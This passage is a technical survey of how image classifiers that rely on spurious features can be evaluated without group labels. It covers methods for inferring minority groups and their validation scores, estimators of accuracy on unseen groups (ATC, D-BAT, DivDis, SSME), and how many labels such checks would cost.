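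Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a reference model that cannot easily memorise minority examples. They train a network without labels to recognise altered versions of the same image, then freeze it and train a linear classifier on top using the class labels. In one test on small photographs, 99% of the images in each class had a kind of texture noise specific to that class. The classifier scored 98.9% on validation images with the same correlation and 36.5% on test images without it, so it depended heavily on the noise. To score a model, they sort validation examples into sets by true label and reference prediction, and take either the average or the lowest of the model's accuracies on these sets. They found the lowest more suitable when there are few classes.

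*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation without Group Annotation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes EVaLS, which retrains only the last layer of an existing network. It retrains on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class in one part of the validation data, and uses the other part to choose among the retrained versions. An example has a high loss if the model gives its correct class little confidence, which is more common in minority groups.

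EVaLS forms its stand-in groups from the second part, using an older method called EIIL. EIIL scales all of the original network's scores by one number, as temperature scaling does, and searches for a division of the examples into two sets, called environments, in which the loss is as sensitive as possible to that number. EVaLS also splits each environment by class and takes the lowest accuracy on any of the resulting sets as its score. EIIL is therefore a confidence method, but its environments still depend on the original network's mistakes. With two classes, shrinking the scores always lowers the loss on a wrong prediction and raises it on a right one, so the search tends to put right and wrong predictions in different environments.

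Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues train the classifier itself to infer groups. They train a network for one to three epochs, then split each class into an "easy" branch of examples the network got right and a "hard" branch of those it got wrong. They then train the network further to predict the branch as well as the class. On Waterbirds, it assigned 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land to the hard branch of the correct class. The pseudo worst-group accuracy is the lowest validation accuracy across these branches, and the method uses it to tune its settings and to decide whether to split the branches again.

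*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for groups using a fully trained model. By then the network fits nearly all its training images, so mistakes and losses no longer separate the groups. According to Kumar, the network fits majority images with a shared rule but memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions on them fragile. The method blurs each training image by a fixed amount and checks whether the predicted class changes, so it measures disagreement between one model's predictions on two versions of an image.

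| Group | Training images | Prediction changes when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |

The flags from the blur cover 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the flagged images belong to a minority group. Kumar uses the flags only for retraining, giving the flagged and unflagged images of each class equal weight. *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses disagreement to choose images for retraining, comparing a network with a copy of itself saved earlier in training. It still uses a small validation set with group labels to choose the final model.

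### Do the scores pick good models?

The cleanest test keeps the training method fixed and changes only how researchers choose the final model. Ghaznavi and colleagues did this for EVaLS. They also tried their environments with DFR, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, and with AFR, which retrains it with more weight on examples where the model had little confidence in the correct class. In UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures, both the background and a second object are correlated with the label. The table shows true worst-group accuracy on test data. The DFR and AFR results in the third column come from earlier papers, so small differences in set-up may also affect the comparison.

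| Training method | Dataset | Model chosen with true groups | Model chosen with inferred environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | Waterbirds | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| EVaLS | CelebA | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| EVaLS | UrbanCars | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| DFR | Waterbirds | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| DFR | CelebA | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| AFR | Waterbirds | 90.4% | 82.6% |
| AFR | CelebA | 82.0% | 72.5% |

Using the inferred environments barely lowered worst-group accuracy for EVaLS but lowered it by 8 to 10 points for AFR. How well a selection rule does also depends on how much the available settings differ. For EVaLS, the best and worst settings in the search differed by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars, so even a poor rule could lose at most about 10 points on Waterbirds.

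Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested groups formed from the original network's mistakes. On CelebA, the model chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy of 48.4%, about the same as the original network's 47.4%. They attribute this to mislabelled and corrupted images, which an ordinary network gets wrong regardless of group. Replacing the original last layer with a random one before sorting the images into right and wrong predictions raised worst-group accuracy to 78.1%.

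The environments are uninformative when the attribute does not help predict the label. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not use the method on CivilComments and MultiNLI because, in the classes they checked, the share of a minority group differed by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points between the two environments.

Inferred groups can be better than recorded ones if the records cover the wrong attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues made images with two spurious attributes and gave the methods labels for only one. At all three strengths of the unlabelled correlation, EVaLS had worst-group accuracy 2.6 to 3.5 points higher with inferred environments than with the incomplete group labels. The standard deviations over three runs were as high as 4.8 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

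The other studies give less direct evidence. On the photographs with texture noise, Tsirigotis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 across models with different settings between their score and average test accuracy over groups, not worst-group accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.69 when they trained the reference model with labels from the start. They explain that such a network may fit the training set completely, in which case the score reduces to ordinary validation accuracy.

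Tsirigotis and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA with their training method. They report 78.5% and 78.9% for Bardenhagen and colleagues, and 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. These figures depend on both the training method and the selection rule, so they do not show which of the two scores is better for selection.

Kumar's retrained model reached 80.8% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 85.8% for retraining with the true groups. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and it tested whether the flags help with training. Kumar does not use them to choose or score models.

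### How close are the scores to the true accuracy?

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues publish enough results to check how useful a score is, although they do not make the comparison themselves. The table shows results for networks with one division into easy and hard branches, averaged over five seeds. In UMNIST, the task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the training set has few examples of the digit 8. CMNIST has five classes of digits, each with its own usual colour. The rank correlation is between the score and true worst-group accuracy across training epochs, including those after a further division.

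| Dataset | Rank correlation | Pseudo worst-group accuracy (validation) | True worst-group accuracy (test) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% | −5.7 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% | −15.9 |
| UMNIST | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% | −16.3 |
| CMNIST | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% | +6.9 |

The score has its highest rank correlation on CelebA, where it is 16 points too low. It is too low on three of the datasets, which is the safer error, but too high on CMNIST. Differences between the validation and test images could explain some of each gap, but probably not 16 points. A high correlation over epochs is fairly easy to get, because the score and worst-group accuracy both tend to rise during training.

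Part of the gap may come from the definition of the score. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues define each group as the validation images for which the network predicts a given branch, and each branch belongs to one class. Accuracy on the group is the share of those predictions that are right, whereas accuracy on a real group is the share of that group's images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network mistakes 50 of 100 waterbirds on land for landbirds and puts them in a branch with 450 landbirds. The branch has 90% accuracy, although the network is right on only half of the waterbirds on land.

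However, the CelebA result doesn't fit this definition. With 88.2% average accuracy and about 15% of people blond, at most about 57% of the network's "blond" predictions could be right, below the reported 70.2%. The experiments may instead have sorted validation images as in training, by true class and whether the early network got them wrong. If so, hard or mislabelled images could explain why the score is too low.

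The environments in EVaLS would probably overestimate worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the share of men differed by 14.1 points between the two environments of the blond class. Since men are about 6% of blond people in the dataset, they could make up only 14% to 20% of the environment with more men. If that environment's images were otherwise typical, a model that was right on 50% of blond men and 90% of blond women would have 82% to 84% accuracy there. Ghaznavi and colleagues report the worst-group accuracy of the models they chose, but not how far the environment-based score was from it.

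Kumar's results show how the same models can fare under different scores. The paper gives test accuracy on all four groups for three models, from which we can calculate each score. The last row assumes that blurring flags the same share of each group in held-out data as in the training data, and that the flagged images are as easy to classify as the rest of their group.

| | Ordinary training | Retrained with flagged groups | Retrained with true groups |
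|---|---|---|---|
| True worst-group accuracy | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Worst-class accuracy, balanced backgrounds | 75.5% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Worst-class accuracy, training proportions | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Worst accuracy on flagged or unflagged images of a class, training proportions | 75.0% | 87.0% | 88.8% |

When groups appear in their training proportions, worst-class accuracy ranks the best model last. Sorting by flags restores the correct order, but the estimates are 18, 6 and 3 points too high, and the error is largest for the model with the lowest worst-group accuracy. When backgrounds are balanced, worst-class accuracy does just as well without flags. The assumption about held-out data may also fail, because if blurring reveals memorised images, as Kumar argues, it may reveal less about images the model has never seen.

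Neither paper on the other two scores reports an average error, in percentage points, against true worst-group accuracy. Bardenhagen and colleagues' poster plots their criterion against true worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on coloured digits and describes the two as well correlated, but gives no correlation coefficient. Tsirigotis and colleagues do report correlations.

Choosing a model by its score also makes that score a less reliable estimate for the model. Tsirigotis and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings on most datasets and kept the one with the highest score. Suppose 64 models all have 80% accuracy on a stand-in group of 100 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the 64 would be about 9 points too high on average if the errors were independent. The actual inflation is smaller because models tested on the same examples share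 much of their error. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues also tuned their settings to maximise the pseudo score, so where that score is too low, the underlying gap may be larger than the table shows. Scoring the chosen model on a separate validation sample would remove the inflation, but not the errors in the groups.

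## Can the failure of a group that was never seen be predicted before deployment?

The stand-in groups in the previous section are useful only if the labelled validation data include members of the real group. Sometimes the data include none, because the group is absent from the place where the data were collected. A developer may still get unlabelled examples before launch, for instance by running the model at a new hospital without acting on its predictions. Otherwise, the developer can only test on inputs that imitate the group.

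### Unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class

Garg and colleagues tested estimators on the four BREEDS datasets, which are built from ImageNet and whose targets contain new kinds of each class, as well as changes such as artificial corruption. They made the same changes to kinds that the models had seen, so the gap between the table's columns shows roughly how much the new kinds add to the error. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling and with negative entropy as ATC's score.

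| Dataset | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | DoC, familiar kinds | DoC, new kinds | GDE, familiar kinds | GDE, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 15.6 | 29.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 9.9 | 23.5 |

ATC, which counts the target examples above a confidence threshold, gave the most accurate estimates throughout. But its error on Living-17 was 2.7 times as large for new kinds as for familiar ones, and the errors of DoC and GDE roughly doubled on every dataset.

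Garg and colleagues tested whether shifts with labels can be used to correct an estimator. On Living-17, they fitted a regression for DoC on labelled, altered images of familiar kinds. On new kinds, the regression cut DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any regression. (These figures come from a separate comparison and differ slightly from the table.) The correction carries over only in part because the line that relates DoC's estimates to true accuracy is different for new kinds.

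In Lu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, COTT estimated accuracy on new kinds better than ATC did in three of these datasets, with an error of 5.5 points on Entity-13. But BREEDS is probably an easier test than a reversed spurious correlation. A new kind of animal can look unlike anything in the training data, which may lower the model's confidence, while a waterbird on land combines a familiar shape with a familiar background, so the model may stay confident. Each BREEDS target also mixes many new kinds, so an overestimate for one can offset an underestimate for another.

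When developers know how the target will differ from the source, they can use that knowledge in *Mandoline*, which weights source examples by slices. They define the slices with short functions, which can be noisy and overlap, or with information supplied with the data, such as the date of a photograph. Garg and colleagues tested a version with a single slice based on the model's confidence, and its errors on new kinds were 22 to 32 points. This is a weak test of the idea because the slice contained no outside knowledge.

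Even well-chosen slices cannot make up for a missing group, because the estimate is an average over labelled source examples. If the source has no waterbirds on land, the method can give more weight to waterbirds on water or to landbirds on land, but a model that relies on the background classifies both correctly.

### Training a second model to disagree

When the source data fit two labelling rules equally well, such as "go by shape" and "go by background", ordinary training usually finds the easier one. A developer can look for the other by training a second model to fit the source labels but differ elsewhere. The method in *Agree to Disagree*, called D-BAT, does this in two steps:

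1. Train a model on the labelled source data in the usual way.
2. Train a second model on the same data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data from another distribution.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class 1, the penalty for each unlabelled input is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

It is 2.35 when both models give class 1 a probability of 0.95, and 0.10 when one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05.

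One test used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour in the training data, while colours in the test data were random. An ordinary network got 12.3% of the test digits right, about the same as guessing. The better of the two D-BAT models got 90.2% right.

Lee and colleagues train their two output layers to make independent predictions rather than opposite ones, because a rule and its reverse disagree on everything while using the same feature. For example, a network that calls birds on land "waterbirds" and birds on water "landbirds" still relies on the background rather than the bird's shape. Their method, DivDis, also has a term that keeps each layer's predicted class proportions close to a preset value, so that neither layer can satisfy the objective by assigning every target image to one class.

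The training objective matters because separately trained networks tend to find the same rule. When Lee and colleagues used a few target labels to choose between two ordinary networks on Waterbirds without minority groups, worst-group accuracy was still 36.0%, far below that of DivDis.

### What the disagreement reveals

When two such models disagree on an input, the source data don't determine its correct label. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right. At most, it gives a worst case for the deployed model's error, as the critic in Dis² does. For the shape and background rules on waterbirds on land, that worst case is 100%.

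The amount of disagreement partly reflects the training objective. If DivDis makes the predictions of two output layers independent, and each layer classifies a share $q$ of the target images as waterbirds, the layers disagree on a share $2q(1-q)$ of the images. If $q$ matches a preset proportion of 23%, as in the Waterbirds training set, they disagree on about 35% of the images, regardless of either layer's true error.

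Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define the spurious ratio of the unlabelled data as the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the correct label. For linear classifiers in a two-dimensional example, they prove that D-BAT finds the true rule when the ratio is 0, and that a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other finds it when the ratio is 0.5.

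The same pattern appeared in a test on pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a car or truck. In the training data, the digit always matched the vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value. Developers cannot measure the ratio without labels, so they can't easily tell which method suits the data.

A target that contains only waterbirds on land has a ratio of 0, which suits D-BAT. It is a problem for DivDis because a layer that relies on the background puts every image in the same class. A constant prediction is independent of any other prediction, so the independence term does not push the second layer to use shape. Only the term for class proportions could make the layers differ.

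Adding more models doesn't solve this. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two models, although Lee and colleagues had found that 20 linear classifiers could cover the whole range of rules in a simple two-dimensional task. The choice of network also matters. On Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could also choose unlabelled data so that one architecture found the true rule while another did no better than guessing, and then reverse the outcome with different data. Agreement between two trained models about a new group is therefore weak evidence that the group is safe, because two models built on a different network might have disagreed.

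Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, turn disagreement into an accuracy estimate. Their starting point is that a second model can check the first if it agrees where the first is right and disagrees where it is wrong. The first condition is usually easy to meet. To meet the second, their procedure tries to reduce the mistakes that the models share, in five steps:

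1. Train an ensemble on the source labels, optionally using the unlabelled target images to adapt it.
2. Mark each target image on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the model's prediction.
3. Give the marked images the labels that the majority chose.
4. Train a new ensemble that also fits these images, with a small weight, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, take the share of unmarked images as the model's accuracy.

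Chen and colleagues tested this on 59 tasks. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, one version reduced estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

They also prove a limit on the estimate's error, which requires the ensemble to be either right or divided about the model's unmarked mistakes. Otherwise, the limit approaches or exceeds the model's whole error rate, so it allows an estimate of 100% accuracy for a failing model. Suppose the model under test and nine of the ten networks in the ensemble classify birds by the background. The majority then agrees with the model about every waterbird on land, so the first round marks none of them. If it marks nothing else either, later rounds have no new labels to learn from.

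### Testing on recombined or generated images

A developer with no data from the group can still look for inputs that combine familiar features in new ways. *Agree to Disagree* tested whether unlabelled data have to come from the target. In one experiment, the source contained only the digits 0 to 4, each in its own colour, and the unlabelled data contained the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. The better D-BAT model still got 90.1% of the test digits right, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training.

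In two other experiments, the training pictures always paired a handwritten 0 with one kind of object and a 1 with another. When the objects were coats and dresses and the unlabelled data showed other clothes, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.0%. When the objects were cars and trucks and the unlabelled data showed other objects, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 58.0%, although unlabelled cars and trucks would have raised it to 73.3%. Substitute data therefore worked less well when the genuine feature was harder to learn.

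The substitute data can also introduce a new shortcut. If the second model can easily tell the unlabelled images from the source images, it can follow the first model's rule on the source images and reverse it on the unlabelled ones, without learning another feature. This could happen if the unlabelled images are blurry or badly pasted.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, generate the unlabelled images instead of collecting them. They train a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, on a source in which several features always go together. They found that the model can produce combinations absent from its training data, such as hearts in new colours. Early in training, many images show new combinations but look unrealistic, and after long training they look realistic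 but rarely show new combinations, so the useful period is in between. Scimeca and colleagues measured this with a classifier trained on every combination of features, which a developer with no data from the group would not have.

They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images and counted the networks that stopped relying mainly on the shortcut. Without this training, every network relied on it. The table shows results for the best of five ways of encouraging disagreement. The last two columns give the networks' average accuracy on data with the same correlations as the training set.

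| Dataset | Shortcut | Networks that left the shortcut, generated images | Networks that left it, real images of new combinations | Accuracy without disagreement training | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (simple shapes) | colour | 11% | 16% | 100% | 78% |
| UTKFace (faces) | ethnicity | 23% | 38% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA (portraits) | pale skin | 9% | 14% | 86% | 65% |

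On every dataset, at least three quarters of the networks still relied on the shortcut, and the average network fitted the source data less well than before. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from less accurate networks, which makes it harder to interpret as evidence of a second plausible rule.

These experiments use generated images to train networks, not to predict whether a given classifier will fail. *Counterfactual Stress Testing*, discussed earlier, comes closer to prediction, but its altered X-rays came from real patients with known diagnoses. An image generated from scratch has no label, so someone has to decide what it shows before it can be used to test a classifier.

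### What labels would cost

Labelling some members of the group avoids these problems. If a model gets a share $A$ of $n$ labelled members right, the 95% interval is about

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a group's accuracy is widest when accuracy is 50%. There it extends about 20 points either way with 25 labeled members, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. Detecting a severe failure takes fewer labels. If a model gets all ten labeled members wrong, its accuracy on the group is below 26% with 95% confidence. Showing that a model is safe takes more labels, since 59 correct answers in a row are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 95%.

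Small labelled samples also compare well with label-free estimates. At 50% accuracy, an estimate from $n$ random labels is off by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. On new kinds in Entity-13, about 37 labelled target images would therefore match ATC's 6.6-point error, and about 53 would match COTT's 5.5 points. In Nonliving-26, five or six would match ATC's 18.3-point error.

The difficulty is finding members of a rare group. The table gives the expected number of randomly chosen examples that must be labeled to find 100 members. All rows except the last use the Waterbirds training proportions.

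| Group | Where the developer looks | Group's share there | Labels for 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | all birds | 1.2% | 8,600 |
| Waterbirds on land | birds on land | 1.6% | 6,300 |
| Landbirds on water | all birds | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| Landbirds on water | birds on water | 14.8% | 670 |
| Waterbirds on land | birds on land, if a fifth are waterbirds | 20% | 500 |

Searching by background lets a developer check only about a quarter as many pictures to find landbirds on water, because landbirds make up a fair share of the birds on water. It helps little with waterbirds on land, since almost every bird on land is a landbird. A developer who can also search by label, for example by collecting captioned pictures of pelicans on grass, needs only about 100 pictures. But captioned pictures may be clearer than those the model will receive, so the measured accuracy could be too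 high.

A second model trained to disagree with the first can also show which images to label. Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 unlabelled target images, and the 200 include all 50 members of an unfamiliar group. If the developer labelled 25 of the 200 at random, about six would be from the group, compared with about one if the 25 were drawn from all 1,000. Lee and colleagues, who label only the most disputed images, needed a single label to choose the better output layer on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. On Waterbirds and CelebA without minority groups, their method did better with four labels than two ways of retraining an ordinary network did with 128. Labelling the most disputed images is an efficient way to choose between models, but it gives a biased estimate of accuracy, which requires a random sample. Any mistakes that both models share would also go unlabelled.

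### Stretching a small labelled sample

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents SSME, a method that combines a few labels with many unlabelled examples. It needs the scores that one or more classifiers give to each example.

1. Fit a statistical model of the scores with one component for each class. A component describes which combinations of scores the classifiers tend to give to examples of that class.
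2. Assign labelled examples to their known class. For each unlabelled example, compute the probability of each class from its scores.
3. Refit the components with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Draw a label for each unlabelled example from its final probabilities, measure each classifier's performance against the drawn and real labels, and average over many draws.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were within 1.5 points of the truth on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. The tasks included predicting hospital outcomes, toxic comments and properties of molecules. SSME's error in estimating accuracy was 5.6 times smaller than the error from using the 20 labels alone. This advantage fell to 3.0 times with 50 labels and 1.6 times with 100, since a larger labelled set gives a better estimate on its own. Fitting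 SSME to several classifiers together also gave better estimates than fitting it to one at a time.

Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated how well classifiers that predict critical outcomes perform within groups of hospital patients. For each group, they used a model fitted to all the patients but only the labels drawn for that group. The table shows estimation error as a fraction of the error from 20 labels alone, averaged over groups and four measures of performance.

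| Method | Age groups | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression from scores to labels | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Dawid-Skene, which combines the classifiers' votes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian recalibration of each classifier | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SSME | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

SSME had the lowest error for all three attributes, though Bayesian recalibration had nearly as low an error for age and race. The baseline is easy to beat because 20 labels spread over several groups leave only a few in each. These groups also mix patients with and without the outcome, so the results don't show how well SSME would work on a group defined partly by its label.

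Estimating a group's performance from drawn labels assumes that the same scores imply the same class probabilities in every group, a version of the stable-signal assumption. A spurious correlation can break this assumption. A random sample of 20 birds with the Waterbirds training proportions has a 79% chance of containing no waterbirds on land. If it contains none, and every classifier gives waterbirds on land the scores of a typical landbird, SSME cannot detect them from the scores or the labels. If one classifier relies on shape, it will favour waterbird for these birds while the others favour landbird, and labels for a few birds with that pattern of scores would show which classifier is right.

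SSME also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. For a group that first appears at a new site, labels from the old site would not meet this assumption, so the developer would have to label a small sample at the new one.
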